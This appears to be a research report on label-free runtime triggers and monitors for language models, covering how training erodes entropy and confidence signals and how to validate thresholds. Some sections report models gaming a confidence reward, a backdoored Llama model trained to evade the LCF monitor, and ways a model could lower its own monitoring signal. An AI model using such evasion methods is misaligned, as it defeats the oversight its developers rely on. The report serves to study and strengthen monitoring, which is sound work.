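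False triggers can disappear in the same way. The request to name any colour set off the old trigger, although it has no wrong answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports a similar task in which models chose a number. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the choice in every pair of base and tuned models, sometimes until the model gave the same number every time. A drop in how often the trigger fires therefore does not, alone, show whether it has lost false triggers, correct ones or both.

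A modest fall in average entropy can cause a much larger fall in the firing rate, because a trigger responds only to the highest values. If entropies followed an exponential distribution and training shrank them all by the same factor, then

new firing rate = (old firing rate)^(old mean / new mean)

The table applies this formula to three measured falls, using a threshold that initially fires on 5% of tokens. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) follows a model from its base version through training on human preferences. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent during 250 steps of reinforcement learning.

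| Source | Mean entropy before | Mean entropy after | Firing rate after, if 5% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 1.175 | 0.776 | 1.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.812 | 0.377 | 0.16% |
| *What Broke & Why* | 0.188 | 0.070 | 0.03% |

The last column is only an illustration. Real entropies are more uneven than an exponential distribution, and about half of a reasoning model's tokens have entropy close to zero. Training also does not shrink all entropies equally.

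With a percentile threshold, the intervention doesn't stop firing in this way. Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion, for example, would still fire on about 5% of tokens, though the model would be more confident at those tokens than it used to be.

Further training can weaken signals based on several sampled answers more than it weakens next-token entropy. On TruthfulQA, Liu found that for 40% of questions, all ten answers from an instruction-tuned model fell into a single group. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. Next-token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603, which is too weak to rely on. The share of single-group questions varied widely across models. It was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B and only 1.0% for its base version, but it was also 1.0% for an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. The share also depends on the grouping rule,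 since a looser rule raised the 40% to 79%.

Training can also raise a signal. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares entropy at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy dropped below 2.5 nats by layer 10 in the base version, but stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20 in a version trained by reinforcement learning. After such an update, a trigger for high entropy in the middle layers might fire on nearly everything, while a trigger for high entropy in the final probabilities might rarely fire.

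### Why reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this lowers entropy. Under a simplifying assumption, the change in entropy at one position is proportional to

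−Σₐ *p*(*a*)² *A*(*a*) *L*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of token *a*, and the advantage *A*(*a*) is how much better than average the attempts containing that token scored. *L*(*a*) is the token's log probability minus the average log probability, so it is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token is likely and raises it if the token is unlikely.

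Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. If training rewards the first token and moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33. If it rewards the second and moves them to 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy rises to 0.61. A competent model's likely tokens are usually its better ones, so training lowers entropy more often than it raises it.

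Many training programs round log probabilities to 16 bits. Petrenko and colleagues show that this rounding makes unlikely tokens harder to promote, which lowers entropy further. Two models trained on the same problems with the same rewards could therefore need different thresholds if their training software rounds differently.

A model can improve without a large fall in entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a version trained with a rule that kept entropy near its starting value still improved on competition mathematics, and it overtook the version trained without the rule. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long searches, distinguishes a gradual decline in entropy as a model becomes confident in useful behaviour from a sharp drop while its scores are still well below what it could reach. It is appropriate for a trigger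 not to fire in the first case but dangerous in the second, and average entropy falls in both.

### What happens when training rewards confidence

Correct answers are usually more confident than wrong ones, so several research groups have tried to train models by rewarding confidence, which requires no answer key. The best-known method is Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It rewards *self-certainty*, which for one token is

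−(1/*V*) Σⱼ log(*V* *p*ⱼ),

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *p*ⱼ the probability of word *j*. The value is 0 when all words are equally likely and grows as the probability becomes more concentrated. An answer's reward is the average over its tokens. On MATH-500, Intuitor raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% that ordinary reinforcement learning reached with access to the correct answers.

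Zhang and colleagues tested how long such gains last. They trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with three rewards: self-certainty, low next-token entropy, and a high average log-probability for the model's own answer. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that all three rewards lower entropy. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 with self-certainty as the reward.

| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
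|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The first two models improved for about 20 steps and then became worse than before training. The instruction-tuned model, which started with low entropy, only got worse. The last model had already trained on a lot of mathematics and kept improving, perhaps because its confident answers were already more often right. The decline after about 20 steps is only a tendency. With low entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B rose to 78.8% on MATH-500 after 80 steps, though its score on a harder competition fell from 50.0% to 30.8%.

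Even the early gains came partly from the model learning to format its answers. The scoring required a particular format, which Qwen2.5-3B often failed to use at first. In the first 20 steps, the number of correct answers in the right format rose from 260 to 288, but the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40, only 261 answers were correct in any format.

The reward also discouraged the model from rechecking its answers, because an answer scores better without high-entropy words such as "but", "wait" and "check". The frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's answers fell by more than a third over 80 steps with the self-certainty reward. Some of this decline was useful, since at the start of training the model sometimes found the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. But after 80 steps of training for low entropy, it added 5, 7,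 −12, −8 and −5, got −5 instead of −13, and finished without checking.

### How far the signal can separate from accuracy

Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding confidence can fail in several ways. When they used gradients to increase self-certainty directly, instead of rewarding answers that were more certain than the model's other attempts, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. When they rewarded low entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating the same character, whatever the prompt. Such text is almost perfectly predictable, so a trigger based on high entropy would not have fired.

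In another test, a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to raise its score by adding an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scoring model changed along with the one in training.

With the standard method, self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better in the Intuitor model than in one trained with the correct answers, although it rose for both kinds of answer. Such a rise would make a fixed threshold useless even as the signal became better at ranking answers, so recalibrating the threshold would have been enough here.

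In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) later trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor under different settings, with worse results. Between steps 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 and entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028, while accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. Updating the scorer along with the model therefore does not always prevent collapse.

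One example is a question that requires the divisors of 284. The model from training step 20 answered correctly, with a self-certainty of 93.7. The model from the end of training wrote out 2 × 142 = 284 while checking its work but still left 142 off its list, and it gave a wrong answer with a self-certainty of 101.6. A trigger that fires on low self-certainty would have been less likely to stop the wrong answer than the right one.

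### Why a statistic stops tracking correctness once training rewards it

Researchers measure the correlation between confidence and correctness on the answers a model usually gives, but further training changes which answers those are. If some rare kind of answer is very confident and wrong, it hardly affects the original correlation, but training that rewards confidence makes it increasingly common.

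Lu and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple model that chooses between three ways of answering a question: hesitant and wrong (certainty 0), fairly certain and right (certainty 1), and very certain and wrong (certainty 2). The model initially chooses them with probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Training for certainty multiplies each of these probabilities by exp(*θ* × certainty), where *θ* grows as training continues, and then rescales them to sum to one.

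The table follows the three probabilities. The last row adds the AUROC of certainty as a sign that an answer is right.

| | *θ* = 0 | *θ* = 2.2 | *θ* = 4 | *θ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant and wrong | 80% | 24% | 2% | 0% |
| Fairly certain and right | 19% | 52% | 25% | 4% |
| Very certain and wrong | 1% | 24% | 73% | 95% |
| Average certainty | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.71 | 1.95 |
| AUROC of certainty | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

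Before training, certainty is an almost perfect signal. Accuracy then rises, which would look like success to anyone watching a test score. By the time accuracy peaks, the signal is no better than guessing, and after that it is worse. Average certainty rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the turning point.

Self-certainty also has no upper limit. In a vocabulary of four words, raising the most likely word's probability from 97% to 99.7%, with the rest split equally among the others, hardly changes what the model writes, but it raises self-certainty from 2.1 to 3.8. Training can therefore keep increasing the reward long after further confidence has stopped being useful.

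The three-answer model is much simpler than a language model, and a real model may not have a rare, confident error that could spread. But the pattern matches what happened to several of the models above. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models rewarded for low entropy or short answers could also pass through a useful phase before collapsing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes more generally that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on evidence from outside the model.

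### Demanding certainty throughout the answer

Lu and colleagues designed Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) to delay or prevent this decline. They suspected that a few extremely certain passages can offset doubtful ones in an average. SIF sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least certain and averages their certainty in ten 100-token windows spread across that ranking. One answer beats another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten windows. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other answers to the same question. SIF ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips questions on which all the remaining answers earn the same reward.

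With SIF, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, while with Intuitor it fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. Across 12 math and science tests, the final SIF version averaged 45.3%, compared with 39.2% before training and 43.5% for Intuitor's best version.

Simpler changes did not work as well. Giving Intuitor's reward to only the two most certain of eight answers produced a higher peak, 75.9%, but accuracy still ended at 6.1%. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers left final accuracies of 0%, 3.1% and 15.1%. These were single runs, but the differences are too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain.

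SIF still rewards certainty. The answers it kept for training were only about 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the full batch. Self-certainty also kept rising, from 92.1 to 94.8 on the problem about the divisors of 284, although the model continued to answer correctly. A runtime trigger based on self-certainty would therefore still need a new threshold after SIF training. The proof about the three-answer model does not cover SIF, so longer training could still eventually cause the same collapse.

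### What a model would need to evade a trigger

None of the models trained for confidence was trying to hide anything. To do so deliberately, a model would need a reason, such as a goal that the intervention blocks. The models Christiano worries about, which behave well in training only for strategic reasons, might have such a reason.

Training can produce the same result in a model that has no such goal, as long as it rewards a low signal. Developers can cause this by accident if they leave an abstention trigger on during reinforcement learning. Every answer that sets off the trigger becomes an abstention and earns no reward, so training favours whatever keeps the signal low. Removing flagged answers from the training data has a similar effect. In both cases the model may learn to avoid the bad behaviour, as the developers hope, or to continue it with a weaker signal.

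Further training could remove the behaviour or only lower the signal, depending on whether the signal can change while the behaviour stays the same. Next-token entropy clearly can, since models already make many errors with high confidence. Internal signals are harder to judge. A network can usually reach the same output through many different internal states, and some of these may produce a weaker signal. If the signal measured something the behaviour required, lowering it would weaken the behaviour too. There is no assurance that a label-free signal does this, because its designers never fitted it to the behaviour.

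A model could also influence its signal without further training, because each token it writes becomes part of the context and affects its later activations. To evade the trigger this way, it would need to know roughly what the trigger measures and how its choice of words changes the measurement. It might work this out from published methods, or by sensing its own internal state if it has that ability. The training experiments do not test either possibility, because they changed the model's weights and did not require the model to know that a signal existed.

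### LCF under pressure to keep its score low

Min and colleagues tested whether LCF, their monitor for unusual updates in every layer, would hold up against a model trained to evade it. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B with a backdoor that made them insult the user, under increasing pressure to keep LCF's score low. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded with LCF running.

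| Pressure to keep the score low | Cue is a single word | Cue is a contextual phrase | Cue is an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Weak | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Moderate | 15.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Strong | 16.5 | 4.0 | 76.5 |

The version of LCF that monitors a single layer did far worse, with 35.0% to 98.5% of attacks succeeding. Min and colleagues argue that this is because a model can suppress a signal at one depth much more easily than at every depth at once, and the comparison supports their explanation.

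But the 76.5% also occurred with every layer monitored. All the layers feed into one score, so the model only had to lower that score rather than pass a separate test at each layer. Monitoring more layers seems to make evasion harder but not impossible.

The researchers also suggest that attacks have a natural limit, because too much pressure would stop the backdoor from working. They base this on the first two columns, where the rates barely rose between moderate and strong pressure. The third column is a reason for caution, because it looked safest of the three at moderate pressure but had the worst result at higher pressure. A stronger test might produce a similar jump in the other two columns.

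The test covered one model, one hidden behaviour and three kinds of cue. It did not include jailbreaks or prompt injections written to keep the score low. The attacker in the test knew exactly how LCF works and controlled the training, so the test does not show how often ordinary training would produce the same result by accident.

### Protecting a trigger from later training

The most direct protection is to keep the signal out of training, which means not using it as a reward or to select training data, and switching off the intervention during reinforcement learning. Choosing among finished versions of a model by which sets off the fewest alarms applies the same pressure as training on the signal, but more weakly. Developers who follow this rule give up an easy way to remove bad answers from the training data.

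Developers who use one signal in training can hold back another for monitoring, but the two have to measure different things. A model trained for self-certainty will also have lower entropy, so an entropy trigger would not provide an independent check. Two of the activation-based methods that Johnston and colleagues compared gave nearly interchangeable scores, so neither would provide an independent check on the other. Liu found correlations of no more than 0.12 between signals of different types, which suggests that more independent combinations exist. However, a low correlation before training does not guarantee that both signals will survive it.

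Developers should also recalibrate after every update by collecting new outputs on ordinary prompts and recalculating the averages and threshold. This corrects a threshold that has shifted by accident, like the one for Anna's door. Before replacing the old values, they can compare them with the new ones and investigate any large, unexplained change. Recalibration alone could hide a bad behaviour introduced by the update. If the behaviour appears on ordinary prompts, the new calibration will treat it as normal, as happened with the two backdoored models that LCF failed to protect.

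A new threshold also cannot repair a signal that no longer tracks correctness. In the three-answer model at *θ* = 4, a trigger recalibrated to fire on the least certain 27% of answers would fire at a constant rate, but 93% of its interventions would fall on correct answers.

Some training methods, including two that Petrenko and colleagues developed, can hold entropy near a target, which might keep an old threshold usable for longer. But these methods also make the signal a target of training, this time pushing it up. A model could keep its average entropy up by varying its wording while becoming more confident about its conclusions, so a normal average wouldn't show that the trigger still works. To check that, developers need to run the trigger on answers they already know to be right or wrong.

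## How can a trigger be validated before it is relied on?

Validation should estimate how a trigger will behave on inputs its designers have not seen, in the system where it will run. The order of the steps matters because designers cannot pick independent test data until they know which data shaped the trigger, and they cannot measure a false positive rate until they have fixed the threshold.

### List where labels entered

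A label-free signal is computed without labels, but most finished systems also depend on choices, such as which layer to monitor, that the designers made using labeled examples. Testing the trigger on the same examples, or on very similar ones, will make it look better than it is.

| System | Examples the designers used | What the examples decided | What a new test should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TERM* | Harmful requests and grade-school mathematics problems | Which layer to monitor in each model | Harmless prompts that are not mathematics |
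| The entropy trend from Nikolenko and colleagues | Harmful and harmless prompts | Whether falling or rising entropy counts as a warning in each model | New prompts, and every new version of the model |
| LCF, from Min and colleagues | 200 prompts known to be clean | The usual range of each layer's update, and the threshold | Clean prompts from other sources, and new kinds of attack |
| GradSafe, from Xie and colleagues | Two harmful and two harmless prompts | The reference gradient, and which slices to compare | Harms unlike those in the reference prompts |

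Labels can influence the choice of a signal even when its formula doesn't use them, which is easy to overlook. Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3-8B, including attention entropy, and found that the layers' updates best separated attacks from clean prompts. LCF's formula uses no attacks, but if they chose its signal because of this comparison, known attacks influenced its design. In that case, their results on the other three models are a fairer test than those on Llama, although the attacks were of the same kinds.

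The labelled examples may also differ in ways unrelated to harm. At the best layers, *TERM*'s attention entropy separated harmful requests from mathematics problems with an AUROC close to 1. The two also differ in subject and style, so the signal at the chosen layer could be detecting mathematics rather than harm. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (hard negatives) would have been a more relevant comparison.

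Picking the best of many scores also tends to overstate how well that score works. Nikolenko and colleagues computed about 40 scores per prompt, from roughly five statistics at each of eight layers. If 40 independent scores were all worthless and were tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, each AUROC would be 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.04, but the best of the 40 would typically be about 0.59. The AUROCs of 0.94 they found on everyday prompts are far too high to be explained by chance, but the difference between one layer and the next could well be, and they describe their comparison of layers as exploratory.

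To validate a trigger, designers can divide the data into three parts before starting. They use the development set to choose the signal, layer and sign, the calibration set to choose the threshold, and the test set once, at the end. If they change the trigger after seeing the test result, they need a new test set.

Related examples have to stay in the same part of the train/test split. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a supervised probe to recognise when a robot-control model is about to fail. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 when a black rectangle hid part of the camera image. But the training and test runs shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised familiar scenes. When the image was shifted instead of partly covered, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

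The paper does not claim to have predicted failures in new episodes. To test whether this is possible, it proposes using new starting positions, checking new tasks, seeds and disturbances separately, and fixing the list of layers in advance. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to keep all of a user's conversations in the same data split, and to do the same with all rewordings of a question.

### Set the threshold for the unit that matters

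The simplest threshold is a percentile of the calibration scores. *Conformal calibration* adds a small correction for the size of the calibration set. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, give the standard formula. Applied to a trigger, it sorts the *n* calibration scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at the score in position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up,

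where *α* is the false positive rate the designer will accept.

A new score can fall in any of *n* + 1 places among the sorted scores: below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. If the new input is just like the others, each place is equally likely, so the chance that its score lands above position *k* is (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1), which is at most *α*. With 200 scores and *α* = 10%, *k* is 181 and the chance is 20/201, or 9.95%.

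The correction is tiny in that example, but it prevents a serious mistake when the target is low. For *α* = 0.1% and 200 scores, the formula gives position 201, which does not exist. At this target, calibration requires at least 999 inputs for any of their scores to serve as the threshold.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in the mix of requests is enough to break it. Suppose a trigger fires on 0.5% of general requests and 10% of coding questions. If 5% of the calibration set is about coding, the overall firing rate is just under 1%. If a team whose requests are 40% coding then uses the system, the rate rises to 4.3%, although neither the model nor the trigger has changed.

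Ashok and May measured the effect of such a mismatch for a different use of internal states. They trained probes to predict a language model's final answer from its activations on the prompt, so that the model could skip the written reasoning whenever the probe was confident. Accuracy rose by 0.46 points on average when the probes were trained and calibrated on data like the test data, but fell by 2.3 points when they were trained and calibrated on other datasets. Ashok and May also replaced the standard formula with a simpler rule, which set the threshold at the lowest confidence level where at least 90% of the validation predictions were right. On one task the probes then agreed with the model's behaviour only 84% of the time, so a target met on validation data may not hold on new data.

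Neighbouring steps of one answer or robot episode share a context, so they are not exchangeable with steps from a new one. Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of steps in undisturbed episodes. Even on the same episodes used to set the threshold, there were 3.32 separate warnings per episode, although warnings were active on only 2.63% of steps. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes in their main test, but an operator would still have to deal with several alarms per attempt.

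A designer can avoid this by scoring each complete answer or episode by the signal's highest value in it, and calibrating on those scores. The false positive rate then measures how often answers are wrongly interrupted, and only the answers have to be exchangeable, not the tokens within them.

Other changes break the assumption regardless of the unit. An update to the model shifts its activations, an intervention alters the text that follows, and an attacker can search for prompts that keep the score low. Reusing the calibration inputs to compute the signal's averages, as LCF does, also breaks the assumption.

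### Collect enough harmless inputs

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so the false positive rate from any one set can be above or below the target. With 200 calibration inputs and a 10% target, the true rate will usually be between 6% and 14%. Only a separate test can show whether the rate for the chosen threshold is acceptable.

If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false triggers in *n* independent harmless inputs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *f*, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

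(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For *f* = 0.1%, *n* must be at least 2,995. A test with no false triggers in 300 inputs shows only that the rate is below about 1%. Each false trigger raises the number of inputs required.

| False triggers seen | Inputs needed to show a rate below 1% | Inputs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
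| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

The smallest test that a trigger could pass is often a poor choice, because an acceptable trigger can easily fail it. A trigger that fires falsely on 0.05% of inputs, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 inputs without a false trigger. The tester should fix the number of inputs and the number of permitted false triggers in advance, because adding inputs until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level.

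These figures also assume independent inputs. Suppose 3,000 messages come from 100 users, 30 from each, and the correlation between two messages from the same user is 0.1. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9, so the test is about as informative as one with 770 independent messages.

The same arithmetic applies to the detection rate. If a trigger detects all 59 bad cases in a test, we can be 95% confident that it detects more than 95% of such cases. This is a much smaller number of cases, but the result applies only to the kind of bad case tested. For example, a test on 59 versions of the same jailbreak provides almost no evidence about whether the trigger detects prompt injections.

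### Rule out length and other simple explanations

A signal may rise on bad inputs for a reason unrelated to harm. For instance, injecting an instruction into an email also makes the email longer. Min and colleagues therefore checked whether length could explain LCF's scores. They compared clean emails and coding questions with copies containing an injected text instruction, using 100 pairs per task on each of four models. In all eight combinations of model and task, longer injections tended to raise the score less than shorter ones, with correlations from −0.17 to −0.67.

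This is good evidence that the score does not simply grow with every added word. But the test included no emails with harmless added text, so the score might rise for any out-of-place passage in an email.

The researchers also measured the effect size before and after adjusting for length, using *Cohen's d*, the average increase in the score divided by the standard deviation of the increases. It was between 1.4 and 3.1 before the adjustment and between 3.5 and 8.6 after it. The paper gives the ratio of the adjusted to the unadjusted effect size as 3 to 7 in one place and 3 to 5 in another, but its tables give roughly 1.5 to 5.

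Even the lower figures should be read with caution. If length changes and score changes correlate at *r*, removing the variation that length explains multiplies the effect by 1/√(1 − *r*²). This factor is only 1.35 for the strongest correlation, −0.67. The rest of the increase probably comes from extrapolating the downward trend to an injection that adds no text, and no such injection exists. The adjusted figures should not count as evidence that LCF is several times better than it first appeared.

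A stronger design would use three versions of each email: the original, a copy with a harmless paragraph added, and a copy with a malicious instruction of the same length added. The two additions should otherwise match. In the paper's printed examples, a bracketed heading such as "ASSISTANT INSTRUCTION" precedes the injected text. If the real prompts included that heading, the harmless paragraph should have it too, so that the trigger cannot succeed by detecting the heading.

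Hard negatives apply the same idea to subject and wording, and using them pushed the entropy trend's performance below chance. A simple extra check is to train a small classifier on only length, language and topic. If it separates the good and bad test cases as well as the internal signal does, the test gives no reason to use the internal signal.

The tester should then repeat the false positive test in every domain where the system will run and report the results for each domain separately, because false triggers can affect some users more than others.

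### Compare with controls and remove one part at a time

Comparing the trigger with a random trigger and a timer, each using the same intervention and the same budget, shows whether the signal identifies good moments to intervene. Both controls are easy to run, and in the earlier results with robots and random steering, they often came close to the real trigger. Comparing the trigger with an always-on intervention shows how much of the benefit requires a trigger.

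A label-free trigger can also be compared with a supervised detector. Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan, which trains a separate classifier for each model and each kind of attack. Averaged over three kinds of jailbreak and plain harmful requests, LLMScan's AUROC was higher by 0.16 on Llama-3-8B but by only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. LLMScan also used far more compute, with 65 to 113 passes through the network for every prompt.

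A large gap like the one on Llama suggests that a better label-free formula might help. If the supervised detector also failed, the designer would have reason to look for a different signal. However, LLMScan was trained and tested on the same kinds of attack. Label-free triggers are supposed to help with unfamiliar harms, so a fair comparison would train the supervised detector on some kinds of attack and test both methods on a different kind.

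Removing a method's components one at a time shows which ones its performance depends on, provided that the tester measures performance on both harmful and harmless inputs, as *TERM* does in its ablations. Those ablations did not include attacks designed to evade the method, so they do not show which components an attacker could bypass.

### Measure what happens after the trigger fires

A trigger that detects problems well can still make the whole system worse if the intervention damages answers or if the problem would have gone away by itself. The second effect can be large, since 43% of failed attempts in the robot experiment succeeded when the researchers simply ran them again.

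Where the stakes allow it, the cleanest test is to decide at random, each time the trigger fires, whether to intervene, and to record the trigger either way. Suppose the trigger fires 1,000 times. If 100 of the 500 cases with the intervention end badly, compared with 150 of the 500 without it, the intervention prevents about one bad outcome for every ten times it is used. Comparing cases where the trigger fired with cases where it did not would give the wrong answer, because the cases where it fired were probably harder to begin with.

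Before switching the intervention on, designers can run the trigger silently on real traffic and record when it would have fired. This is safe and gives a realistic false positive rate for the first intervention in each answer. It cannot show the effect of feedback, because an intervention changes the later states that the trigger measures. The final measurements therefore have to come from the complete system with the intervention switched on.

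Testers should measure an outcome users care about, such as whether the answer was correct or the robot finished the task. They should measure it separately for inputs where something was wrong and inputs where nothing was wrong.

### Spend a few labels after deployment

Validation tests a trigger on the inputs available at the time, but later inputs will differ. A label-free signal can detect that change but can't show whether the model's outputs have become worse. Checking a small random sample of outputs can show this.

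Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, a paper from March 2026, built a system around this idea for image classifiers. Their system, Drift2Act, compares the latest 256 images with a reference set, using signals such as the distance between their activations and the change in average entropy. Before it takes a costly action, it requests the correct labels for a random sample of up to 64 of the last 1,024 images. It then calculates an upper limit for the current error rate:

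upper limit = error rate in the sample + margin for sampling error

If the limit is at most 20%, Drift2Act keeps running and makes only low-cost adjustments. Above 20%, it abstains and schedules either a rollback to an earlier version of the model or retraining. In the paper's cost units, one retraining costs as much as 240 labels, so a few labels are worth buying if they prevent even an occasional unnecessary retraining.

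The table gives the false-intervention rate, the share of time steps when the system intervened even though the error rate was already within the target.

| Images | Drift2Act | Without the label check | Retraining on a schedule | Adapting at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples from several hospitals | 10% | 16% | 21% | 82% |
| Objects in photographs, paintings and sketches | 13% | 19% | 23% | 85% |
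| Small photographs with artificial changes | 9% | 17% | 20% | 80% |

The system unnecessarily retrained or returned to an earlier version on 1 to 2% of steps with the label check and 2 to 3% without it. The check also reduced the number of steps with an error rate above the target, from 7, 11 and 8 on the three sets of images to 0, 1 and 0.

When Lamaakal and colleagues requested labels at a fixed rate instead of concentrating them on suspicious periods, the false-intervention rate on the first two sets rose to 21% and 24%. Part of that rise may be due to how the rate is defined, because a label request counts as an intervention.

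The published formula does not fit these results. For a sample of *n* labels and a 5% chance of error, it gives a margin of

√(log(*π*²*n*² / 0.3) / 2*n*)

With 64 labels, the largest sample the system requests, the margin is 0.30. Even if all 64 predictions were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be 30%, so the system could never confirm that the rate was below 20%. It would need at least 173 labels with no errors, and more under the stricter version that covers every time step. If Drift2Act had followed the formula, it would always have abstained, and its false-intervention rate would have been close to 100%. The experiments must have differed from the description, so the rates in the table are weak evidence until someone reproduces them.

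The general method does not depend on that formula. An operator of a language model can have people check a random sample of answers every week, and a larger one when the trigger's firing rate changes. The sample has to include answers on which the trigger did not fire, since the checks would otherwise not find the cases it missed. The checks also have to be quick. In the hospital test, Drift2Act took 54 steps to recover from a change when labels arrived immediately and 78 when they arrived 100 steps late.

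### Plant harms to look for

Harmless inputs are plentiful, so testers can measure a trigger's false positive rate as precisely as they need to. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the main reason to use a label-free trigger is to catch harms for which nobody has examples, and testers need examples to count how many the trigger catches.

The usual substitute is to plant a known harm and see whether the trigger finds it. The backdoored models used to test LCF and the models trained to answer differently for Bob are both planted cases. Companies also test whole audits this way. A post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, listed under January 2026, describes a test of whether the company's pre-release checks could catch models it had trained to sabotage it overtly. The checks could, according to the post's title, but a model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch.

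A harmful tendency that researchers plant in a model may leave a different trace from a real one. Researchers usually plant it through brief training on a narrow set of examples, whereas a tendency that developed over all of a model's training might be spread more thinly through the network. The location of the signal also varies among known attacks. In Min and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks caused their largest disturbances in the first few layers, prompt injections mostly in the middle, and backdoors mostly in the later half. Someone who validated a late-layer trigger on planted backdoors might conclude that it detected attacks in general, when it monitored the wrong layers for jailbreaks.

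Planted cases are more informative if testers plant the same harm by different methods, such as training, instructions and altered documents, and keep some kinds of case out of development. Testers can also make some planted behaviours weak or rare, and train the model to keep the signal low during others. They should plant harmless behaviours in the same way, for example by training a model to answer in French when the prompt contains a certain word. A trigger that fires as often on the French answers as on the harmful ones is detecting the planting rather than the harm.

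The number of kinds of harm tested limits the conclusion more than the number of prompts does. If a trigger detects all ten kinds planted by a tester, the same calculation as for false triggers shows with 95% confidence only that it would detect at least 74% of kinds drawn from the same source. Real harms do not come from that source, and no statistical method can correct for an unmeasured difference between them and the planted ones.

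For this reason, a trigger that has passed every available test should still be one safeguard among several.

### A test plan for an imagined entropy trigger

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer runs an assistant that uses the company's manuals to answer 10,000 questions a week from repair shops. Earlier checks found that about 4% of its answers are wrong. The company wants to stop an answer and pass the question to an employee whenever next-token entropy, averaged over several tokens, exceeds a threshold. It decides in advance that at most 3% of correct answers may be interrupted.

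Staff first label 1,000 answers as right or wrong and use them to choose an averaging window of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The company records this as a use of labels and does not reuse these answers for testing. Suppose the best window is 8 tokens.

The company sets the threshold using 1,000 correct answers to questions from other shops. Each answer's score is its highest 8-token average. The company aims for a 2% false positive rate, to leave some room below its limit, so the threshold is the 981st-lowest score.

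For the final test, staff mark 5,000 new answers from shops that appear in neither of the earlier sets. About 4,800 of them should be correct and 200 wrong. The company fixes these requirements before anyone looks at the results:

| Question | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Does it interrupt too many correct answers? | The 4,800 correct answers | At most 120 interrupted |
| Does it catch wrong answers? | The 200 wrong answers | At least 80 caught |
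| Does it fire on harmless uncertainty? | 300 correct answers to questions with several good solutions, and 300 in a second language | At most 10 interrupted in each group |
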